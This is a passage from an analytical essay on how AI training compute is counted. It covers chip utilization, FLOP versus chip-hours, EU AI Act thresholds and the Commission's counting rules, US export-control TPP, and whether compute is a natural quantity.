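Some of the lost utilization came from chips waiting for other chips. DeepSeek divided the model's layers among groups of chips, and each group needed results from its neighbours. Each training step took 19.93 seconds, including 2.06 seconds of this waiting. *Tale of Two Cs* (Pati, Aga and colleagues, 2023) projected that communication between chips would grow to 40–75% of training time, because chips were getting faster more quickly than the networks connecting them. DeepSeek largely avoided this by transferring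 data while the chips computed.

### Beam

Beam and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same model count, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or 3.2 million chip-hours. That is about a fifth more chip-hours than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took, even though the GB300's peak BF16 throughput is 2.3 times that of the chips DeepSeek used.

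Reflection reports 21% utilization for steady training and 18% averaged over all executed steps, including the slow ones after restarts. Both are shares of the dense BF16 peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The numerator leaves out the input embedding, recomputation and the attention products, which made up about 2% of the operations in pretraining.

These figures cover only the time when the chips were training. The company reports that 77% of the 21.9 days went to steps that contributed to the final model. The rest included 103 recoveries from failures and 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. Over the whole period, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the 6ND count is 13% of their capacity.

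| Run | Operations counted | Time covered | Peak used | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Weights and full attention matrix | Steady training | BF16 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Weights and unmasked half of attention | Steady training | BF16 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6ND | All pretraining hours | BF16 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6ND | All pretraining hours | FP8 | 17% |
| Beam | Weights only | Steady training | BF16 | 21% |
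| Beam | Weights only | All executed steps | BF16 | 18% |
| Beam | 6ND | All 21.9 days | BF16 | 13% |

Someone who knew only Beam's chips and dates and assumed the typical 30–50% utilization would get a capacity count 2.3 to 3.9 times the model count.

Utilization was lower still when Reflection extended Beam's context window, at 13.7% for sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for 512,000. Part of this drop comes from the company's formula, which leaves out attention. At 512,000 tokens, attention could take up to 2.4 times as many operations as the weights. If a single document filled each sequence, including attention would raise the 7.7% to about 17%, or 26% if the masked half of attention were also counted.

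Low utilization is also common outside the largest projects. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 21% of the H100's BF16 peak for continued training of two small Qwen3 models on Turkish text. A recommendation model in *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reached only 1.43% of the peak of NVIDIA's A800. Most of that model is large lookup tables, which need memory traffic but almost no arithmetic.

### Work and cost

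One view is that operation counts leave out memory and utilization by design, because they describe the work and not the machine. If Beam had trained without interruptions, its utilization would have been higher, but the final model would have been the same. A scaling law predicts a model's quality from its size and training data, and the chips' idle time does not affect that quality. For this reason, *VGGT-Prime* (2026), a paper on reconstructing 3D scenes from images, presents FLOP as a "hardware- and implementation-agnostic measure of computational cost."

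This is a good defence of the count as a measure of work, but not as a measure of running time. The same paper reports that a rival model, SparseVGGT, needs fewer FLOP than FastVGGT but runs no faster. SparseVGGT splits its work into many small programs, and starting each one takes time. A developer who compared the two by FLOP alone could pick the slower model.

The objection to the count is that developers choose architectures partly for how well they run on the available hardware. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, which presents models that predict the forces between atoms. An earlier version used a form of attention whose operations grow in proportion to the number of neighbouring atoms, but memory limited its speed on modern chips. For the larger model, they switched to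 standard attention, whose operations grow with the square of the number of neighbours, because it uses the chips' matrix units better and because they wanted a more expressive model.

DeepSeek also adapted its model to its chips. Connections between the H800s in one server are about four times as fast as connections between servers. In DeepSeek-V3, the router chooses eight experts for each token, and these could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek limited them to at most four servers, which halves the worst-case communication time. This doesn't change the operation count, because each token still uses eight experts.

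Comparing architectures by FLOP can favour one that takes more chip time to train, because utilization differs between them. Suppose design X needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and design Y needs 6 × 10²³, but X achieves 35% of the H100's peak BF16 throughput and Y only 15%. Training X then takes about 800,000 H100-hours and training Y about 1.1 million, so Y takes about 40% more chip time despite needing 40% fewer operations.

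Adding memory traffic to the count would not solve this, because the number of bytes moved depends even more on software than the number of operations does. FlashAttention and simple attention software perform nearly the same arithmetic but move very different amounts of data. The balance between arithmetic and memory also changes with every chip, so a combined measure would need new weights for each one. It is simpler to report chip-hours and chip type alongside the operation count. DeepSeek reported its chip-hours and chip type, and published the parameter and token counts needed to estimate the operations.

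The operation count predicts model quality better than chip-hours do, though chip-hours are the better measure of cost. If two laboratories trained the same model on the same data, one at 20% utilization and the other at 40%, the first would use twice as many chip-hours. A scaling law fitted to chip-hours would therefore predict a better model from the first run, even though both runs trained the same model.

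## How laws count training compute

Legislators have used operation counts rather than chip-hours to measure the scale of training runs. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Act doesn't explain how to calculate the number of operations, so the European Commission did in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

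The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than that to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider then has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another.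 It gives the same 10²³ threshold, so these dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision.

### The Commission's counting rules

For the 10²³ threshold, training compute means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission uses a broader cumulative total, which covers everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

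| Compute | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from (distillation) | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
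| Experiments that help only by teaching the developers something | No |
| Evaluations and tests for dangerous behaviour | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

The legal count leaves out recomputed activations, so it is closer to the model count than to the executed count. A run that recomputes every forward pass performs $8ND$ operations but counts as $6ND$.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Suppose one model with $N$ parameters does both, using $2N$ operations to generate a token and $6N$ to train on it. If the samples have equal length, generation takes $200N$ operations and training takes $60N$, per token of sample length. The counted total is $260N$ if the samples are private but only $60N$ if the developer makes them public,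 although the chips do the same arithmetic and produce the same model. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

Under paragraph 125, providers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The ten-day run on 1,000 Rubin chips from the earlier example would therefore cross the 10²⁵ threshold in NVFP4 but stay far below it in BF16.

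Providers can choose between two methods. The hardware-based method calculates compute from the hardware's capacity. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For some transformers, the Commission accepts as an approximation the 6ND rule, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six.

The guidelines don't specify which format's peak rate to use in the hardware method, and the choice can double the result. For DeepSeek-V3, the reported chip-hours, the FP8 peak and a utilization of 50% give 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold and three times the 6ND count. The term "GPU utilisation" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the share of peak arithmetic that a run achieved or the share of time that the chips were busy. Monitoring software reports the share of time, which can be far higher.

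Whichever method a provider uses, the true figure must, in the provider's best judgement, be within 30% of the reported estimate. If a provider reports 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure can therefore be between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. Two providers whose training runs each used 10²⁵ FLOP could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ and both be within the margin.

### Model H

To justify the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. The highest estimate, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, is for "Model H", a language model with only one billion parameters. Among the language models, it is the only one for which the Commission used the hardware method.

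The Commission took its data from a model card, which gives 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. These details match Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the card for a model with 1.23 billion parameters that Meta released in September 2024. The card also gives the number of pretraining tokens, "up to 9 trillion", so we can use both methods:

$$370{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5 = 6.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

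$$6 \times (1.23 \times 10^{9}) \times (9 \times 10^{12}) = 6.6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The hardware estimate is ten times the 6ND estimate, and the 10²³ threshold lies between them. Model H is therefore presumably a general-purpose model under the Commission's hardware method, but presumably not under its 6ND method. The difference is much larger than the Commission's 30% margin, so at least one of the estimates must be unacceptable by its own standard.

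The 50% utilization is an assumption, which the Commission also made for an image model in the same list. But a lower utilization can't easily explain the whole gap. At the 21% that Reflection reported for Beam, the hardware estimate would still be 2.8 × 10²³. The two methods give the same figure only if utilization was about 5%.

The GPU-hours probably cover more than the 6ND estimate does. Meta describes them as the total GPU time required to train the model and doesn't break them down. They don't include the work of the larger "teacher" models, whose outputs served as training targets, because the card lists 86,000 hours for that separately. They may include several things that the token count leaves out:

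- Post-training. The 9 trillion tokens are for pretraining only, but Meta then ran several rounds of fine-tuning. These included rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and the developer keeps the best. Generation uses many chip-hours for few operations.
- Training before pruning. Meta pruned the model, which means that it removed parts of a larger network, and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. If some of the hours went on the larger network, each token took more operations than 1.23 billion parameters would suggest.
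- Failed or repeated runs, and time when the chips waited for data.

Meta's model card also covers a larger model with 3.21 billion parameters. If both models trained on 9 trillion tokens, the larger one needed 2.6 times as much compute under the 6ND rule, but Meta reports only 1.24 times as many hours for it.

| Model | GPU-hours | 6ND | Hardware estimate at 50% | Ratio | Utilization implied by 6ND |
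|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 billion parameters | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10²² | 6.6 × 10²³ | 9.9 | 5% |
| 3.21 billion parameters | 460,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 8.2 × 10²³ | 4.7 | 11% |

So the ratio between the two methods' results varies even between two models of the same family, from the same developer and trained on the same type of chip.

The hours would make more sense if most of them went on work common to both models. A straight line through the two models' hours and parameter counts gives 314,000 hours that don't depend on model size, plus about 45,000 hours per billion parameters. The smaller model's own share would then be 56,000 hours, and its 6ND count would imply an ordinary utilization of 33%. Any two points lie on a line, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Meta training a shared larger network and dividing the hours between the models.

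If Meta pruned the small model from Llama 3.1 8B, it isn't obvious which training hours should count. The cumulative total includes the training of weights that a developer starts from but excludes the training of a teacher used in distillation. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the small model's two teachers, so its training would fall under both rules. To apply the 10²³ threshold, the provider would have to decide whether updates made before pruning were updates to the smaller model.

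With the 6ND count, Model H goes from the highest estimate in the Commission's list to the lowest. This might not have changed the threshold, since five of the other seven models are clearly above 10²³. But the choice of examples did affect the threshold. The consultation draft proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10²³ after deciding that several smaller models that academic and non-profit groups had trained for research did not represent the models that the Act should cover.

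### Footnote 13

The European Commission accepts the 6ND rule for "some dense large language models". Under footnote 13, the number of parameters must be significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context, so that attention, which the rule leaves out, adds a negligible amount of compute.

Almost every model meets this condition. One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900, and a model with a billion parameters has more than 90,000 times that many. Such a model would fail the condition only with a context of 12 billion tokens or more.

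The fraction almost certainly comes from the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites in footnote 14. (Footnote 13 refers to a "footnote 16", but the numbering ends at 14.) In their count, attention adds operations equal to $s/(12d)$ of those on the weights, which is small when the width $d$ is much larger than one twelfth of the context length $s$. Their condition is on the model's width, typically a few thousand, but the Commission seems to have replaced the width with the number of parameters, which is in the billions.

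Consider a standard transformer with 20 layers and a width of 2,048, which has about a billion parameters. It passes the test in footnote 13 at any realistic context length:

| Training context | One twelfth of it | Width ÷ one twelfth | Attention adds, masked half left out | Attention adds, masked half counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 171 | 12 | 8% | 17% |
| 8,192 | 683 | 3 | 33% | 67% |
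| 131,072 | 10,923 | 0.19 | 533% | 1,067% |

At 8,192 tokens, attention already adds more than the Commission's 30% margin allows. If a provider trained this model on 14 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule would give 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold, but including attention would bring the count to at least 1.1 × 10²³, which is above it. A provider could leave attention out in good faith, because the footnote describes it as negligible.

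The mistake matters less at the 10²⁵ threshold, where models are usually much wider. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is 16,384 wide, attention at 8,192 tokens adds only 4 to 8%. It matters most for small models near 10²³, which the Commission works through in its annex.

The same footnote describes $6PD$ as the "non-embedding compute", although the guidelines define $P$ as the total number of parameters. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 2,048, a separate input embedding table holds 262 million parameters. In a model with one billion parameters in total, including this table in $P$ would make $6PD$ overstate the operations on the weights by 36%, which would roughly cancel the attention operations it omits at 8,192 tokens. Model H avoids this problem because it uses a single matrix for input and output.

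### Bit lengths and memory in US export controls

US export controls rate chips instead of training runs, and they don't treat all formats alike. Since October 2023, the Commerce Department has used a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, so $2 \times \text{MacTOPS}$ is usually the rate on the chip's specification sheet. The bit length is that of the widest input, so a wider accumulator does not change the result. The formula treats integer and floating-point operations alike and uses dense rather than sparse ratings. For a chip that supports several formats, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP.

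A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and some chips with lower scores also need one if their performance is high enough for their area. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip and format | Peak (10¹² operations/s) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,978 | 8 | 15,824 |
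| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 16 | 64,000 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 (training) | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |

Multiplying by the bit length makes the H100's rating independent of format, but Rubin's rating still varies with format. When the scores differ, the highest one counts.

The European Commission could have weighted training operations by bits in the same way, but it isn't clear that this would make the count a better guide to a model's capabilities. Kumar and colleagues estimate that counting all operations equally overstates an 8-bit operation's contribution to training by 20%, and that weighting by bits understates it by 40%.

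TPP also doesn't measure memory bandwidth, which can limit a chip's speed more than arithmetic does. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a peak of 148 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which gives a TPP of 2,368, about half the threshold. Its memory bandwidth was 4.0 × 10¹² bytes per second, higher than the H100's 3.35 × 10¹². By the roofline model, the H20 would therefore generate text for a single user about 20% faster than an H100, even though its peak FLOP/s is only 15% of the H100's.

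In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department put a memory limit into a published rule, agreeing to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has the same peak arithmetic as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, meets both conditions. A chip with the same peak arithmetic but faster memory could exceed the bandwidth limit.

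Laws on training have no equivalent of the memory limit in export rules. None is needed to judge a finished model, because slow memory delays training but doesn't change the result. Export rules concern what a buyer could do with a chip, which includes running models as well as training them.

### "Integer or floating-point operations"

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California used the same phrase and number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act later that year. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶ "computational operations", giving integer and floating-point operations as examples, and added a condition that the compute cost more than $100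 million.

Legislators probably included integer operations in these laws so that a developer couldn't escape them by training in an integer format. That isn't much of a risk on Rubin, which is far slower with integers than with FP8, but it could be on other hardware. Read literally, the laws would cover every integer operation that a chip performs, including memory address calculations, which no developer counts.

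The EU definition mentions only floating-point numbers, which it describes as typically "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent". Eight-bit integers that share a scale factor might fit this description, so the EU and California could well reach the same result for a training run that uses integer arithmetic.

The California law specifies that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, but it doesn't include counting rules like the Commission's. For example, a developer with a 6ND count of 8 × 10²⁵ who recomputed every forward pass would have executed about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations. The Commission would leave out the recomputation, but there is a case for including it under the California law, which refers to the computing power "used".

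The executive order also set a threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second at their theoretical maximum, without specifying a number format. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach that in BF16 and half as many in FP8. It would take 25,000 Rubin chips in BF16 and fewer than 3,000 in NVFP4. A speed threshold with no fixed precision becomes stricter each time chip makers introduce a faster narrow format.

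### Is a rough proxy enough?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability and defends it mainly as convenient. Nobody can write a complete list of the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, and many small companies need a test they can apply cheaply. Training compute combines model size and amount of data in one number, so one threshold can replace two. A provider can also estimate it before training ends, whereas a capability test needs a trained model.

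The thresholds don't settle a model's classification by themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the 10²³ criterion "not an absolute rule". A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is capable enough. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk.

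Moderate errors in counting compute matter little for models far from a legal threshold. Training runs differ in size by many orders of magnitude, and an error of a factor of two can misclassify only models within a factor of two of the threshold. An official deciding which companies to contact can tolerate some mistakes, particularly if the companies can appeal.

The defence is weaker for models near the 10²³ line, and there are many of them. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the line and another 126 that might be. Outside experts couldn't tell which side of the line more than a third of these candidates were on.

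Providers know more than outsiders about their own training runs, but they can still choose how to count the compute. Suppose the 6ND count for a model is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Attention adds 10% if the provider leaves out the masked half, for a total of 9.4 × 10²⁴, or 20% if the provider includes it, for a total of 1.02 × 10²⁵. All three figures are within 30% of one another, but only the last exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, so a provider could honestly report a total below it.

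The Commission could remove most of this discretion by prescribing one formula that specifies which parameters to include and whether to count masked attention. This would take providers almost no effort, because they know their own architecture and token counts. The Commission could keep the hardware method as a check and ask for an explanation when the two results differ by as much as they do for Model H.

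A common formula would also help companies that modify models made by others. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that spent 5 × 10²² FLOP on Model H would be over that limit if the original took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and well under it if the original took 6.5 × 10²³.

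## Whether training compute is a natural quantity

The AI Act set a threshold in floating-point operations, and the European Commission later decided which operations to count. The Commission may have been choosing how to measure a definite amount of compute that every training run already had. Or there may have been no definite amount until someone chose the rules, just as nobody has a taxable income until a legislature defines one.

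A natural quantity, such as mass, exists independently of our accounting choices and appears in laws because of what it is. If training compute is natural, a better counting rule comes closer to the true amount, but if it is only an accounting convention, a better rule serves some purpose better.

### What philosophers ask of a quantity

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, treats any collection of things, however arbitrary, as a property. Any two things then share infinitely many properties, so sharing one means very little. Lewis singles out a small minority of properties as natural, the ones that make things resemble each other and give them their causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being metallic, for example, is fairly natural but not perfectly so.

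According to Lewis, physicists discover natural properties and laws together. They concluded that quarks have a property called colour because they couldn't find a satisfactory system of laws without it. Lewis defines laws as the regularities in the description of the world that best combines simplicity with information.

How simple a description is depends on the vocabulary it uses. Lewis points out that we could reduce any theory to a single short axiom by inventing a predicate F that applies to things only if the theory is true, and then writing "everything is F". He rules this out by requiring the basic terms to refer to natural properties. A simple law is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is natural if someone defined the quantity to make the law simple.

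The most influential account of when numbers can represent things is the representational theory of Krantz and colleagues, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains using rods. We can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can join them end to end. Numbers can represent length because "greater than" matches "longer than" and addition matches joining. Any two scales that preserve this structure differ only by a constant factor, as inches and centimetres do. The constant-ratio test applies this criterion to counting rules.

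Operation counts add like the lengths of rods joined end to end. If a chip performs one computation and then another, the total count is the sum of the two. It is harder to find an equivalent of laying the rods side by side to see which is longer. Suppose one run performs 10²⁴ operations in FP8 and another performs 6 × 10²³ in BF16. On H100s at peak speed, the BF16 run takes longer, at about 170,000 chip-hours against 140,000. But if 1.2 FP8 operations have the same effect on loss as one BF16 operation, as the scaling law of Kumar and colleagues implies, the FP8 run does more training. Which run is bigger therefore depends on whether we compare them by time or by effect on loss.

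A third approach starts from the measurement procedure. Bridgman, who examined the basic concepts of physics in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), held that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light are two concepts. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both if the results agree, within experimental error, wherever both methods apply.

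On this view, the model count, the executed count and the capacity count are different quantities. They sometimes differ too much to share a name. For Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the capacity count was ten times the 6ND count.

Most philosophers now reject Bridgman's strict view, partly because it makes every procedure automatically correct. But an analyst who assumes 50% utilization when the chips achieved 20% overestimates the number of operations. So at least one fact, the number of operations the chips performed, doesn't depend on how anyone measures it.

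The physicist Bridgman's warning about stretching concepts is still useful. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, at which all existing gauges failed, so he had to create new measures as he went. AI developers have similarly extended a count from the era of FP32 training and dense models to 4-bit formats and mixture-of-experts models.

### Thermometers

Scientists need a reliable way to measure a quantity to test a theory about it, but they need a theory of the quantity to know that the measurement is reliable. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, calls this the problem of coordination. Temperature is the best-known example.

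People first ordered things from hot to cold by crude and ambiguous methods. Later they built thermometers that use the expansion of a fluid. Suppose two thermometers with different fluids both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but in a warm bath one reads 50 and the other 44. Each maker assumes their own fluid expands evenly with temperature. To check, they would need to know which steps in temperature are equal, which requires a thermometer they already trust.

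The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people chose a standard. The choice wasn't arbitrary, because mid-nineteenth-century experiments showed that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others, and scientists settled on air. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this history as a series of "epistemic iterations", in which a rough concept allows people to build an instrument, the instrument allows them to improve the concept, and the improved concept leads to a better instrument. Scientists now define the kelvin by fixing the value of a physical constant, so the definition doesn't refer to any particular material.

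Rules for counting compute are like thermometers filled with different fluids. They all give higher numbers for bigger training runs, but the ratio between two runs depends on the rule. A good fit doesn't show which rule is right. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* fitted power laws to the best model size for a given amount of compute, first leaving the output matrix out of the count and then including it. Both fits had an R² of at least 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but their exponents differed by more than 0.1. Correcting the warmup then brought the exponent closer to Chinchilla's but lowered R² slightly, to 0.993.

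The dispute over the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws was something like an epistemic iteration. It led researchers to correct the count and the training settings, and the model size they then recommended for Chinchilla's compute budget was close to Chinchilla's actual size. This is some evidence that there is a real quantity for the count to measure.

Training compute differs from temperature in two ways. Air thermometers could have disagreed, so it was informative that they agreed, whereas two analysts who apply the 6ND rule to the same parameter and token counts must agree because they are multiplying the same numbers. Scientists also eventually had a theory of temperature that didn't depend on any one fluid, but nobody has an equally general theory of compute. Complexity theory fixes operation counts only up to a constant factor or a polynomial, and no theory of training gives the value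 of an operation in every number format.

### The argument that compute is natural

The case for a natural quantity has three premises:

1. Loss follows a simple regularity in training compute over many orders of magnitude.
2. The regularity stays the same when the hardware changes.
3. Quantities that figure in such regularities are natural.

There is strong evidence that loss depends on compute in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law across eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the model hardly mattered, as a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

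The regularity also doesn't depend on the peculiarities of human language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained transformers on random walks, which are sequences produced by moving at random from point to point in a network. The transformers followed scaling laws even when the data contained no power laws.

### Is the law about compute, or about parameters and tokens?

The compute in these laws is usually calculated. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it as $6NBS$, where $B$ is the number of tokens per batch and $S$ the number of training steps. $BS$ is the number of training tokens, so this is the 6ND rule. For predictions, they recommend a further estimate, the compute a run would have needed to reach the same loss with much smaller batches. Their eight orders of magnitude refer to this estimate, which isn't a count of the operations the chips performed.

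Pearce and Song derive a law in compute from a law in $N$ and $D$. They take the Chinchilla formula for the loss, replace $D$ with $C/6N$, and find the $N$ that gives the lowest loss for each $C$. Part of the result is true by definition. If the best $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$, then $D$ must grow as $C^{0.27}$, because their product is proportional to $C$.

Compute alone doesn't determine the loss. The table gives the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts, with Epoch AI's refitted constants, for three runs with the same 6ND count.

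| Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 14.3 trillion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.75 |
| 7 billion | 143 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.17 |
| 700 billion | 1.43 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.79 |

A well-proportioned run could match the loss in the first row with over 200 times less compute.

$C$ could be a natural quantity even though it is calculated. Physicists calculate density from mass and volume, and density is not a mere convention. But the three runs in the table have the same product $ND$ and different losses, so $ND$ alone does not determine the loss.

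The defender can also say that the law applies only to well-proportioned runs, for which compute does determine the loss. That is true, but it would be equally true of many other quantities. Suppose that developers had a limited budget of $B = N^pD$ for some power $p$, instead of a budget of operations. Minimizing the Chinchilla loss for each budget gives:

$$N^* \propto B^{\beta/(\alpha+p\beta)} \qquad\qquad L - E \propto B^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+p\beta)}$$

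With $p = 1$, the budget is proportional to $6ND$, and the loss above the floor falls as $B^{-0.178}$. With $p = 2$, the budget is $N^2D$, which doesn't count anything in particular, and the loss above the floor falls as $B^{-0.118}$. Both are exact power laws over any range, so the straight line on a logarithmic plot doesn't show that operations are special.

Training a dense model by the usual method takes about $6ND$ operations because of how matrix multiplication works, so a developer's compute budget limits $6ND$ and not, say, $N^2D$. In the law, this budget constrains the choice of parameters and tokens, which determine how well the model learns.

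*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) also defines scaling laws as a relationship between parameters, tokens and loss. The form of that relationship isn't settled, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues that one-dimensional fits describe the data better than the common two-dimensional formulas. If the Chinchilla formula is only approximate, so is any law in $C$ that researchers derive from it.

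### Kaplan's "cleaner" scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count $N$ because this "produces significantly cleaner scaling laws". Models of different depths then fell on a single curve, except for those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions, whereas with embeddings included the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on the number of parameters.

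Two small models illustrate this. Both use Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and context of 1,024 tokens, and both share one matrix between the input and output embeddings.

| | 2 layers, width 512 | 24 layers, width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32.6 million | 32.0 million |
| Non-embedding parameters | 6.3 million | 18.9 million |
| Weights multiplied per token, output matrix included | 32.0 million | 31.7 million |

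The two models have almost the same total number of parameters, but the deeper one has three times as many non-embedding parameters. In Kaplan's law for large datasets, loss falls as $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of non-embedding parameters, so the deeper model's loss should be about 8% lower. This looks like an effect of depth when loss is plotted against total parameters, but both models are on the same curve when it is plotted against non-embedding parameters.

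There is a good case for calling this a discovery. When Kaplan and colleagues counted only the parameters outside the vocabulary table, models with the same count reached nearly the same loss at any depth from 2 to 207 layers. Physicists accepted quark colours for a similar reason, because the laws were unsatisfactory without them. It is also plausible that parameters inside the layers lower the loss more than extra parameters in the vocabulary table.

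Using training compute as the variable could be called curve-fitting, because researchers chose it for how the plots looked. Lewis's example of the predicate F shows that any law can be made simpler by choosing the right variable. A fairer test is whether the variable also works in cases the researchers didn't use to choose it.

The evidence supports a finding about parameters but not about compute. Kaplan's plots covered models trained almost to convergence, where compute wasn't the limit. The researchers then used the same $N$ to calculate compute, which left out the output matrix, although the chips have to multiply by it. The two models in the table need almost the same arithmetic per token, but Kaplan's $6N$ is three times higher for the deeper one. The resulting law for the best model size failed when developers extrapolated it to large runs.

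This example is a problem for the view that training compute is a natural quantity. An accurate count of operations would be the same for both models, though one should learn better than the other, while the less accurate count predicts the difference. The two counts are nearly the same for large models.

### Does the law survive a change of hardware?

If researchers calculate $C$ as $6ND$, changing the hardware can't change the law, because the formula has no term for hardware. Kaplan and colleagues expressed compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit based on a machine's speed, but they didn't need to know any machine's speed to calculate it.

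If $C$ is the executed count, the premise is more interesting but false. A developer who moves a run to chips with less memory may recompute activations, which raises the count by up to a third without changing the loss.

A real test would need chips that differ in ways that affect training itself, such as their number formats. Researchers could train the same set of models in BF16 on one chip and NVFP4 on another, then fit a scaling law to each set. If only the constant differed, an NVFP4 operation would be a smaller unit of the same quantity. If the exponents differed, no fixed conversion factor would make the two counts equivalent. Wang and Mahoney proved that the exponents differ in a simple linear model with rounding in the forward and backward passes, but there is still too little evidence to tell whether they differ in language models.

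The premise is trivially true of the model count, false of the executed count, and uncertain when the number format changes.

### Do regularities need natural quantities?

The third premise is too strong. Lewis argues that the fundamental laws involve perfectly natural properties, and that laws which follow from them fairly directly tend to involve fairly natural ones. But he accepts that some true regularities involve unnatural properties. Within a single year, loss probably varies smoothly with the money developers spend on training, but we wouldn't conclude that dollars are part of the structure of the world.

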